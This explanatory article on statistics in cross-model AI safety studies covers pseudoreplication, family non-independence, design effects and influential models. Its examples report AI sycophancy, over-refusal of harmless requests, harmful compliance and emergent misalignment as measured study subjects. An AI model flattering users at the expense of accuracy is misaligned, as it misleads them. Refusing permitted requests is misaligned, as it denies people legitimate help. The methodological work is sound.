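# Statistical inference from a handful of models in cross-model safety studies

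## What a trend across models claims, and what counts as one observation

A cross-model study measures several AI models and draws a conclusion about models in general from the differences between them. AI safety researchers run many such studies because developers keep building larger language models and nobody knows in advance which problems will grow or shrink with size. A common subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have also looked for trends in truthfulness, deception and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The result is usually a plot of the behaviour against model size, with a line through a few points.

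*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) surveyed published trends across a range of safety risks and found that most comparisons involve two to five sizes within one model family. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a training recipe and data and differ mainly in size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, comes in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model may have answered thousands of test questions, however, so a study can look very well supported if one counts questions but barely supported if one counts models.

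### The anatomy of a cross-model study

These studies follow much the same procedure. Researchers choose a handful of models and a set of test questions or prompts, called items, and give every item to every model. A program or another language model grades the answers, and the researchers average the grades to get one score per model. They then plot the scores against scale, which is the size of a model measured by its parameter count (the number of adjustable values set during training) or its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Since sizes run from hundreds of millions of parameters to hundreds of billions, the scale axis is usually logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the size by a fixed factor.

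*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) used this design with six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model received 173,810 pairs of a fantasy character's description and an AI-generated portrait. For each pair, it scored how well the two matched from 0 to 100 and explained the score. An evaluation counted as sycophantic when the score was at least 70 but the explanation covered less than 30% of the described features.

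| Model | Parameters (billions) | Sycophantic evaluations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 0.45 | 22.28 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 11.09 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 | 12.01 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 | 10.47 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 5.98 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 8 | 8.45 |

A regression line is the straight line closest to the points, and its slope is the change in the outcome for each step along the scale axis. The slope for these six points is about −11.5, which means the rate of sycophantic evaluations is about 11.5 percentage points lower with ten times the parameters. The correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how tightly the points follow a line. Shah and colleagues report r = −0.963.

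The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −15.9 to −7.0. The method used to calculate it would capture the true slope in 95% of repeated studies. The p-value is 0.002, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if scale and behaviour were unrelated. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Both calculations use six data points and assume they are independent. The 173,810 items affect the calculations only by making the height of each point more precise.

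Some studies also put the outcome on a logarithmic axis because they expect a power law, in which multiplying scale by a fixed factor multiplies the outcome by a fixed factor. The equation is B = a × S^α, where S is scale and B is the outcome. Taking logarithms gives log B = log a + α log S, a straight line whose slope is the exponent α. Canale fitted a power law to the computing power needed to bring the success rate of attacks on a set of text classifiers under 10%. The estimated exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A classifier ten times as large thus needs about four times as much defensive computation, with an interval from 2.6 to 6 times.

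### Description, prediction and cause

A plot like the one in *SycoPhantasy* can support a description of the models in it. On these portraits, the larger models among the six gave fewer sycophantic evaluations. The only relevant sample for this claim is the items, which are numerous enough that each percentage has an error of about 0.1 points or less. The ranking is therefore hard to dispute under the paper's definition of sycophancy, although the definition itself is open to dispute.

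Readers usually also want a prediction for an untested model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the line gives 8.7%, and the prediction interval, the range in which that model's result is expected to fall, runs from about 3.4% to 13.9%. The interval is that wide because models of equal size differ. The two 7-billion-parameter models in the table, for example, are 4.5 points apart. The line soon stops making sense beyond the tested sizes, since it reaches zero near 40 billion parameters and then goes negative.

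Even the wide interval is valid only if the new model comes from the same pool as the old ones, and it is unclear what that pool is. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the field has no clear principles for what counts as a representative sample of language models. A trend found in one model family can predict another family badly. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) measured sycophancy on medical questions in Qwen 3 and Llama 3. Sycophancy fell clearly as Qwen 3 models increased in size from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, while the trend in Llama 3 was weaker, and its 8-billion and 70-billion models stayed more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size.

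The stronger, causal claim is that scale itself changes the behaviour, so that the same developer using the same recipe with more parameters would get a less sycophantic model. The six vision-language models were not assigned sizes at random. They come from different model lines, with different data and training methods, and any of these could have produced the pattern. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models can weigh evidence better, and also that they tend to have seen more varied training data, which would not be an effect of parameter count. To separate size from recipe, Canale asks for families with at least five sizes, spread over a hundredfold range and trained on the same data in the same way. Even Qwen 2.5 falls somewhat short, because its sizes also differ in architecture and pretraining settings.

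Statisticians treat models as "fixed" when the conclusion concerns only the models tested, and as "random" when those models stand in for a wider population. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the difference with simulated data in which three language models grade students' writing. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the averaged grades reach 0.98 with the models treated as fixed and 0.93 with them treated as random. The higher figure supports only a claim about those three models, and Kishore asks that reports specify which kind of claim they are making. Cross-model safety studies often omit this, and their abstracts then generalize to other models from statistics that support conclusions only about the models tested.

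### Why more items do not replace more models

Suppose a researcher wants the average rate of some behaviour across models of a certain kind, and tests M models on N items each. Every model has its own true rate, and these rates vary from model to model with a variance of τ². Because the items are finite in number, each measured rate also carries an error with variance σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. One model's score therefore has variance τ² + σ²/N, and the average of M independent scores has variance

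τ²/M + σ²/(M × N).

The number of items appears only in the second term. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of the whole sum. The next table uses a between-model standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a single-answer standard deviation of 50 points, the largest possible for yes-or-no items.

| Models | Items per model | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
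|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.3 |

With five models, the error stays near 4.5 points however many items the researcher adds. Twenty models with 50 items each give a much smaller error with a tiny fraction of the answers. For simplicity, the formula treats item errors as independent across models. In practice, all models usually answer the same items, so an unusually hard set shifts every score together. Adding items reduces that error too, but doesn't change τ²/M.

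The same holds for a slope. The points scatter around the line partly because models differ in ways other than size, and adding items does not reduce that part of the scatter. In *SycoPhantasy* the scatter around the line is about 1.7 percentage points and the item error is 0.1 or less, so ten times as many portraits would leave the confidence interval practically unchanged. Canale calculates how the number of model sizes affects the precision of a power-law exponent. With five evenly spaced sizes over a hundredfold range, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.87 times the residual standard deviation (in natural logarithms). With seven sizes, the multiplier falls to 0.63. Estimating the exponent to within 0.1 from five sizes would require each measured value to be within about 11% of the true curve.

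Testing each model on more items still helps, but only up to a point. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) uses the same variance formula for people and trials in psychology. In all eight of its data sets, one person's trials varied more than different people's averages did. In a reaction-time task, the standard deviation was 151 milliseconds within a person and 41 between people. By the formula, the spread of measured scores is 156 milliseconds after one trial each, 53 after twenty and 42 after two hundred, and no number of trials takes it below 41. Safety benchmarks with thousands of items per model are generally at the stage where adding items barely reduces the spread.

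Pseudoreplication is biologists' term for counting the wrong thing as an observation. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, illustrate it with the hypothesis that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one male and one female brain five times each gives ten measurements, as does weighing five brains of each sex once, but only the second design can test the hypothesis. Lazic and colleagues found that of 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, 46% had pseudoreplication and only 22% had clearly counted the right unit. They also argue that later analysis cannot fix the wrong choice of unit, because it cannot supply the missing animals.

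Researchers can easily make the same error with language models, because generating another thousand answers takes little effort. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists that treating one model's responses as independent participants inflates the sample size and narrows the confidence intervals. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluation data as nested, with answers inside items, items inside subject areas, and variation both within and between models. Analyses that ignore these levels tend to overstate effects. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the variation at each level separately.

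The point also applies to AI graders. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, broke down the variation in 350,000 scores that language models had given to other systems' answers, and found that adding items does not reduce the error from graders disagreeing about particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two graders reached a reliability of 0.75 with 30 items, while one grader needed 77. A single grader could not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

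A handful of models also gives little information about the size of τ². In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between the three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Corrections that treat each model as a cluster of answers also need more models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper on cultural values, the usual minimum is about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

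### How strong a correlation has to be

When each model counts as one observation, the p-value for a correlation depends only on r and the number of models M. The test converts r to t = r × √(M − 2) / √(1 − r²) and compares it with a t distribution with M − 2 degrees of freedom, because fitting a line uses two parameters. Solving for r at p = 0.05 gives the weakest correlation that can reach significance with M models.

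| Number of models | Smallest r for p < 0.05 | Share of variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 77% |
| 6 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 15 | 0.51 | 26% |

With three models, r must exceed 0.997, and with two, the line always passes through both points, so the trend can't be tested. These thresholds assume that the models are independent. Models from one family resemble each other, so the correct thresholds are often higher.

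In *SycoPhantasy*, only one of the two measures reaches the correlation of 0.81 needed for significance with six models. The correlation for the sycophancy rate is well above that threshold. The Bluffing Coefficient, a continuous measure of how far a model's score exceeds the evidence it cites, gives r = −0.743 and p = 0.090, which would have been significant with ten models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used thirteen models to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. It found a correlation with size of 0.67 (p = 0.012), which would not have been significant with six models.

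A null result from five models is therefore weak evidence against a trend. If the true correlation were 0.6, which most sciences would consider respectable, only about one such study in five would detect it. The studies that do detect a trend exaggerate it, a general problem of small samples that Baker and colleagues also describe. Any significant correlation from five models is at least 0.88, whatever the true value, so a collection of small published studies will make trends across models look stronger than they are.

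### The Gemini sycophancy audit

An audit of Google's Gemini models shows how a study can count its many responses as observations instead of its few models. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave 350 prompts to eight model variants from three generations. The prompts pressed for agreement in seven ways, from false premises to demands for praise. Keough ran each prompt under three conditions: with no safety instruction, with a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and with a long reasoning protocol. Including some repeated runs, this produced 8,830 responses. A Gemini model, run separately, scored them from 1 (neutral or refusing) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

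One question was whether larger models resist better. Gemini Pro is the larger tier and Flash the smaller. In generation 2.5, Pro averaged 1.94 and Flash 1.71, so the larger model was worse by 0.23. In generation 3.0, the two Pro variants together averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53, a reported difference of −0.06 in favour of the larger tier. Keough describes this as inverse scaling in one generation and a return to standard scaling in the next. He supports this with an interaction test, which checks whether the gap between tiers differs between generations. The result was F(1, 6486) = 18.29, with p around 0.00002.

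An F statistic compares the variation an effect accounts for with the variation left over. The 6486 in brackets is the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate the leftover variation, calculated as 6,490 responses minus four group averages. Lazic and colleagues used this quantity to spot pseudoreplication, since it should never exceed the number of true units. If the claim is about larger and smaller models, the units are the six models in the test.

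The six models also don't quite match those in the comparison. The 6,490 responses cover both generations in full, so they include 2.5 Flash-Lite, a still smaller tier that the +0.23 leaves out. Generation 2.5's overall average of 1.83 implies that Flash-Lite scored about 1.84. The smallest and largest models in that generation therefore both did worse than the middle one, which is hard to call inverse scaling. In generation 3.0, the two Pro variants score 1.42 and 1.50, a larger gap than the one between their average and Flash's score.

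If we treat the six variant averages as the data, the interaction is roughly F(1, 2) = 3.2, with a p-value near 0.2. Two degrees of freedom are too few for a trustworthy test, but the rise in the p-value from 0.00002 shows how much of the apparent certainty came from counting each response as a separate observation.

Keough acknowledges that responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The differences between generations remain in a reanalysis by prompt. However, correcting for repeated prompts does not increase the number of models.

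The test is reasonable for a claim about named models, apart from the repeated prompts. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, deliberately uses the same kind of statistic. Six models of about 7 billion parameters answered 1,497 questions, and F(5, 7480) = 4.45 shows that their accuracies are not all equal. The models are fixed and the questions are the sample, so the conclusion extends to further questions of the same kind. Read the same way, the Gemini audit supports the claim that the gap between the Pro and Flash tiers changed from generation 2.5 to 3.0 on prompts like these, as scored by this judge. A company choosing between Pro and Flash could use that result, with some caution about the 3.0 figures because the main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the best-scoring variant.

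The test does not support a prediction about the next Pro model, let alone another developer's model. Keough lists testing only one model family as a limitation, yet writes elsewhere in the paper that the lack of progress in resisting sycophancy "likely generalizes beyond Gemini". Keough is more careful about cause, and says that the design does not identify a mechanism for the 2.5 result. Pro and Flash are product tiers that may differ in training as well as size, so even a firmly established gap between them would not show the effect of scale.

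## Why models from one family are not independent

Significance tests for a trend across models assume that each model is an independent observation, an assumption that two sizes of Qwen 2.5 fit badly. If something in Alibaba's training made the 7-billion-parameter model unusually sycophantic, it probably did the same to the 14-billion-parameter one, so a researcher learns less from testing both than from testing two unrelated models. How much less depends on what the models share and on whether the researcher is estimating an average or a slope.

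### What models share

Models in one family usually learn to predict text from the same pretraining data, and they read it through the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. They also usually go through the same post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training probably matters most for safety studies, because developers use it to shape behaviours such as refusal and flattery.

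Even pretraining data overlaps between developers. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, grouped models by the similarity of their outputs and found OPT, Pythia and Falcon models mixed together. Three organisations made these models, but all three used data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Models from different developers are more closely related when they share a base model or a teacher. Many open models start from the weights (the trained parameters) of another company's base model. Others learn from the outputs of a teacher model, a method called distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, for example, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by training a small Qwen model on the outputs of its own large model, R1. A study that sorts models by company would put these related models in three families.

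Researchers can easily get such histories wrong. In *Spanner*, which describes a method for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, Ritch (2026) notes that a published benchmark of related models wrongly lists Qwen2.5-7B as Nemotron's parent. Ritch also checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two models had weights that showed no relation to the listed parent, and several others were closer to a different model.

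Some ties between models may never become public. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X v3. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no stated connection between them.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

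A model's true score can differ from the overall average because its whole family is high or low, or because the model differs from its relatives. Call the variance between families τ_F² and the variance within them τ_W². The intraclass correlation is the family share of the total:

ρ = τ_F² / (τ_F² + τ_W²).

At ρ = 0, a model's family gives no information about its score. At ρ = 1, all members of a family have the same true score. ρ is also the correlation between the scores of two models from one family.

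Now take M models in families of m members each. If the models were independent, their average would have variance τ²/M, where τ² is the total variance between models. Within a family, each model also has m − 1 relatives, and each relative adds a covariance of ρτ². The variance of the average becomes

(τ²/M) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing M by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent models that would carry as much information.

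For 15 models in three families of five, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is 15/3.4, or about 4.4. If individual models vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 if families are ignored. The standard error would be smaller if the 15 models came from more families.

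| Families | Models per family | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 1.6 |

Adding more sizes to the same three families helps very little. As each family gains models, the effective sample size approaches a limit of 5, which is the number of families divided by ρ.

A weak correlation in large groups can inflate the variance as much as a strong correlation in small ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect formula to test prompts that evaluators write from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4.

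### Why a slope behaves differently

The figure of 4.4 applies to an average and should not be carried over to a trend. Write the score of one model as

y = α + u + (β + v)x + e,

where x is the logarithm of its size, α the overall level and β the overall slope. The family's own shift in level is u, its own shift in slope is v, and e is the model's individual deviation. Subtracting the score of a small model from that of a larger one in the same family removes α and u. The difference is (β + v) times the gap in size, plus the difference between two individual deviations. A family that is sycophantic at every size therefore does not disturb the comparison.

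If every family has the same slope, this cancellation makes the slope estimate more precise. Suppose all three families come in the same five sizes. The variance of the estimated slope is then 1 − ρ times the variance from 15 unrelated models of those sizes, or 0.4 times in the example. A regression that ignores families treats their differences in level as noise, so its confidence interval for the slope is too wide.

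*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured factual recall in 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Recall rose with the logarithm of size in all four model families. The slope was about the same for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but Llama models recalled more than the common line predicted for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models recalled less.

Differences in slope between families do not cancel. If slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 5 points per tenfold increase in size, the average slope from three families has a standard error of at least 5/√3, or 2.9 points. Testing more sizes within each family cannot bring it below that. Three slopes leave two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate. In the medical sycophancy results for Qwen 3 and Llama 3, one family improved clearly with size and the other much less,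 which suggests that such differences occur in safety behaviour.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of knowledge across languages, gives each family its own level and slope in its regressions. It warns that leaving these terms out makes confidence intervals too narrow. That is correct for an average, and for a slope that differs between families. But when every family has the same model sizes and the trends are parallel, leaving them out makes the slope's confidence interval too wide.

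### When families reverse the trend

Families rarely come in the same sizes, so differences in their overall levels can distort the slope of the outcome against model size. The invented data below show how large this distortion can be. Each family has three sizes, and the outcome is the percentage of sycophantic answers.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Sycophantic answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
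| A | 1, 2, 4 | 30, 32, 34 |
| B | 4, 8, 16 | 20, 22, 24 |
| C | 16, 32, 64 | 10, 12, 14 |

Within each of the three families, sycophancy rises by 2 points per doubling of size. The family averages are 32%, 22% and 12%, and each family's typical size is four times that of the one before, so the between-family slope is −5 points per doubling. A single line fitted to all nine models falls by 3.6 points per doubling, with r = −0.79 and p = 0.01. In this example of Simpson's paradox, a researcher who ignored families would report a significant improvement with size, even though sycophancy gets worse with size in every family.

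The pooled slope is a weighted average of the between-family slope (−5) and the within-family slope (2). Here, 80% of the variation in log size lies between families and 20% within them, so the pooled slope is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 2 = −3.6. The between-family slope gets most of the weight whenever each developer's models span a narrow range of sizes and typical sizes differ widely between developers.

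Such a pattern could arise if size itself increased flattery but the developers of larger models trained harder against it. The pooled line might still predict how another model from the same market would behave. But it would mislead a developer who wanted to know how scaling up the same recipe would affect flattery, because the within-family slope is what estimates that effect.

Some studies already separate the effect of size from the effect of family. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small models repeat an action that has just failed, and found that the tendency was weaker in the larger model of a family. Models of similar size from different developers could differ greatly, so the study bases its claim about scale on the within-family comparison and uses the trend line across all models only as description. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative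 Thinking* (2026) pooled its model families, then repeated the analysis within two of them. The correlation between size and similarity to brain activity was 0.90 across five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 across six Qwen 2.5 models. Agreement between two separately trained families is better evidence for an effect of size than a single pooled correlation of the same strength.

### Do related models make the same mistakes?

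Much of the evidence that models are not independent comes from their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues measured how often models made the same mistake on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

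After adjustment for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes more often than models from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. These effects are small compared with the roughly 40% agreement between models that shared neither. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, regardless of who built them.

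*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions about images. The question-by-question correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Bugaud also calculated an effective dimension of 2.86 from all the correlations. It would be 17 if the models were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical.

Families explain little of that reduction. Only 15 of the 136 pairs share a family, and some of those are nearly the same model, such as two runs of Molmo2-8B with different prompts. With the average correlation, the design-effect formula gives 1.75 effective models. Lowering every same-family correlation to 0.53 would raise this only to 1.79. Most of the correlation is common to all the models, partly because some questions are hard for all of them.

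Studies of AI graders report similar losses of independent information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 grader configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, with an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. It also tested a prediction, made before the study, that correlations would be stronger within families. They were 0.19 higher in one data set, but family did not explain the shared errors in general.

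Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found no distinguishable family effect. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.51 million answers. For each model and question, they averaged the error on a logarithmic scale. These averages correlated at 0.833 between models of the same family and 0.825 between models of different families (p = 0.36).

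| Study | Models or graders | Same-family correlation | Cross-family correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | 17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 | 0.833 | 0.825 |

The Fermi result is a weaker counterexample than it looks. At most 22 of the 105 pairs share a family, and all but one of those are pairs of Qwen models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers also push all the correlations up, which leaves less room for a difference between same-family pairs and the rest. Models of the same generation did correlate more strongly than models of different generations (0.871 against 0.824, p = 0.02).

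Pairs of models are not independent observations either, because different pairs can share a model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used 703 pairs from only 38 models, with each model in 37 pairs, so they calculated uncertainty by resampling models. The models came from 20 providers but gave answers that were close in meaning. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar training data, similar methods and possibly distillation have made models converge.

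### Shared mistakes and shared deviations from a trend

These correlations measure whether two models get the same questions wrong. None of them can be used as ρ in a scaling study, where ρ has to describe whether related models' average scores lie on the same side of the trend line.

Suppose two models of equal size each fail 30 of 100 questions. Their errors are perfectly correlated if they fail the same 30, and negatively correlated if they fail 30 different ones. Either way, both models have a 30% failure rate and lie the same distance from the trend line. A set of questions that is hard for every model raises all the failure rates together, which moves the line up but need not change its slope. Bugaud's 2.86 therefore matters for a vote among 17 models, but it cannot replace 17 in calculating the p-value of a trend.

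Evidence about average scores is scarcer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. From over 7.1 million responses, they concluded that both behaviours are more stable within families than across them. On one benchmark, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose only from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and compliance with harmful requests stayed below 0.12% across the Llama generations. Qwen models consistently refused fewer harmless requests.

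Their statistical test was inconclusive, with p = 0.07 for wrongful refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance. The reported F statistics are consistent with a comparison of just two families with three models each. The F statistic for wrongful refusal implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.6, the value in the example above, but the 95% interval runs from zero to more than 0.99.

The correlation also depends on the behaviour. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models from six providers. Robustness is how steady a model's moral judgements stay within a role, and provider explained 96% of its variation on a logarithmic scale. Sorting the models into six groups at random would explain about 36%. For susceptibility, which is how much the judgements shift between roles, the study found no family structure. The 15 models therefore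 count as little more than six independent observations of robustness, but perhaps close to 15 of susceptibility.

Two studies of medical uses found weaker family effects. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models under six conditions and found that family accounted for 9% of the variation in accuracy and 17% of the variation in dangerous overconfidence. The total variation includes differences between conditions, so these percentages understate family's share of the differences between models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) estimated no remaining variance between families in safety violations after adjusting for model size and release date. When there are few families, an estimate of zero is weak evidence that family has no effect, but it does show that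 apparent family differences can come from differences in size and release date.

### How biologists handle shared ancestry

Biologists had the same problem when they compared species. Ten closely related finches with long beaks and similar diets may reflect one evolutionary event, so they should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence that diet shapes beaks. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how researchers first tried to choose only unrelated species, which meant discarding most of their data. Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 article *Phylogenies and the comparative method* offered a way to keep every species.

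Felsenstein compared differences between relatives. Two sister species share what they inherited from their common ancestor, so any difference between them arose after they split, independently of the rest of the tree. His method assumes that a trait drifts randomly up or down, with a variance proportional to the time elapsed. Dividing each difference by its expected standard deviation puts recent and ancient splits on the same scale. The method then compares averages of whole branches further down the tree, and the resulting differences can go into an ordinary statistical test. Subtracting one Qwen 2.5 model's score from another's follows the same logic.

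Alan Grafen's method of 1989 does this in a single regression, through generalised least squares. In matrix form, the estimated coefficients are

b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y,

where y holds the outcomes and X the predictors. V is a covariance matrix built from the tree, and two species with a long shared history get a large entry in it. For language models, the simplest tree splits once into families and then once into models. V then has 1 on the diagonal, ρ for two models of the same family and 0 elsewhere, the same assumptions that produce the design effect.

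This correction would not resolve the paradox in the invented data, because the slope it gives depends on ρ. The slope is −3.6 points per doubling at ρ = 0 (the pooled slope), −0.9 at ρ = 0.6, and +1.1 at ρ = 0.9. The method treats differences in level between families as random noise unrelated to size, so its estimate mixes the between-family and within-family slopes in proportions set by ρ. Reporting the two slopes separately avoids the dependence on ρ.

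A full family tree can represent how models within a family are related, which a list of families cannot. *Computational Typology* (2025), on the comparison of human languages, notes that a single term for each family ignores this structure. Llama 3.1, for instance, is more closely related to Llama 3.2 than to Llama 2. Accounting for ancestry often improves the estimate of uncertainty rather than the point estimate. *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) found that leaving out ancestry usually changes point estimates little. The exception was a data set with eight observations from one lineage and one from another, an imbalance that would not be unusual in a study with many Qwen models.

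### Family trees of language models

Researchers have already drawn such trees for language models. Yax and colleagues built one from 111 open and 45 closed models by adapting a method from genetics. They treated a prompt as a gene and the text a model produces next as the variant of that gene. Each model continued 128 prompts 32 times, and the researchers compared only the first four characters, so that different tokenizers would not distort the result. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of two models' answers that begin in a given way, the similarity is

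S = Σp₁p₂ / √(Σp₁² × Σp₂²),

summed over all prompts and beginnings. The distance is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

For five Mistral-based models with known histories, the method recovered the correct tree from mathematics prompts. With code prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. The larger trees mostly grouped models by family. The distances also predicted benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68. *LLM DNA* (2025) built another tree from model behaviour, and this tree largely followed the order of development, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

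Ritch's weight-based method recovers documented descent better than PhyloLM. Among 117 models, it correctly separated 35 of 49 known groups of a model and its descendants, while PhyloLM separated 20. For a safety trend, however, descent through weights may be the wrong kind of ancestry to measure. Developers often train the sizes of a family separately, so the models can share data and post-training without sharing weights. On Ritch's scale, two Pythia models trained on nearly the same text are almost unrelated, with a distance of 1.55 out of a maximum of 1.57.

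PhyloLM detects some of this resemblance. Among models with no documented descent from one another, its median distance was 0.78 for pairs from the same laboratory and 1.16 for pairs from different ones, while the weight-based distance was 1.57 for both. But models with similar outputs on mathematics prompts may not have similar deviations in sycophancy or deception. A researcher would have to show that the tree predicts those deviations before using it to correct for them.

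No published study appears to have used a tree of language models to correct a safety trend. Yax and colleagues mention scaling laws as a possible application but leave it to later research. Merging complicates such a correction because a model with two parents does not fit on a single branch, and Ritch writes that "LLM lineages are not trees." Biologists have a similar problem with hybrid species, and *Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios* (2026) tests how their methods perform when ancestry forms a network.

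The small number of models may be harder to overcome. Biologists often use Pagel's lambda to estimate how closely a trait follows the tree. Lambda is a number between 0 (ancestry is irrelevant) and 1 (the trait follows the tree fully) that multiplies the covariances in V. Macklin-Cordes and Round note that lambda becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 species. Most cross-model safety studies have fewer than 20 models.

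## How one very large or very small model can decide the slope

The slope of a regression line depends most on the models furthest from the average size, even when all the models come from unrelated developers. Cross-model studies often include one model that is much larger or smaller than the rest. In *SycoPhantasy*, for example, five of the six models have 4 to 8 billion parameters and the sixth has 0.45 billion. With so few models, a single one can determine the slope, the p-value or both.

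### Leverage and Cook's distance

Ordinary regression picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, which are the vertical distances between the points and the line. Leverage measures how strongly one model's position on the horizontal axis lets it pull that line towards itself:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx.

Here n is the number of models, x is the logarithm of a model's size, and x̄ is the average of x. Sxx is the sum of the models' squared distances from x̄. The first term is the same for every model, and the second grows with the model's distance from the average. If a model's score rose by 10 points, the line at that model's size would rise by 10 × h points. For a straight line, the leverages add up to 2, so the average among six models is one third. Leverage does not depend on the outcome (Carnegie Mellon University, *Lecture 20*, 2015), so a researcher can calculate it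 before testing any models.

A model with high leverage moves the line only if its score breaks the pattern of the others. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the two conditions in one measure, now known as Cook's distance:

D = (e²/2s²) × h/(1 − h)².

Here e is the residual and s² is the estimated variance of the scatter around the line. D measures how far the line shifts when one model is removed, relative to the uncertainty in the line's intercept and slope. Cook suggested that removing a model should ideally leave the estimate well inside its 10% confidence region, and that a shift to the edge of the 50% region may be cause for concern. With six models, those limits correspond to D of about 0.11 and 0.83.

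### Two studies with one extreme model

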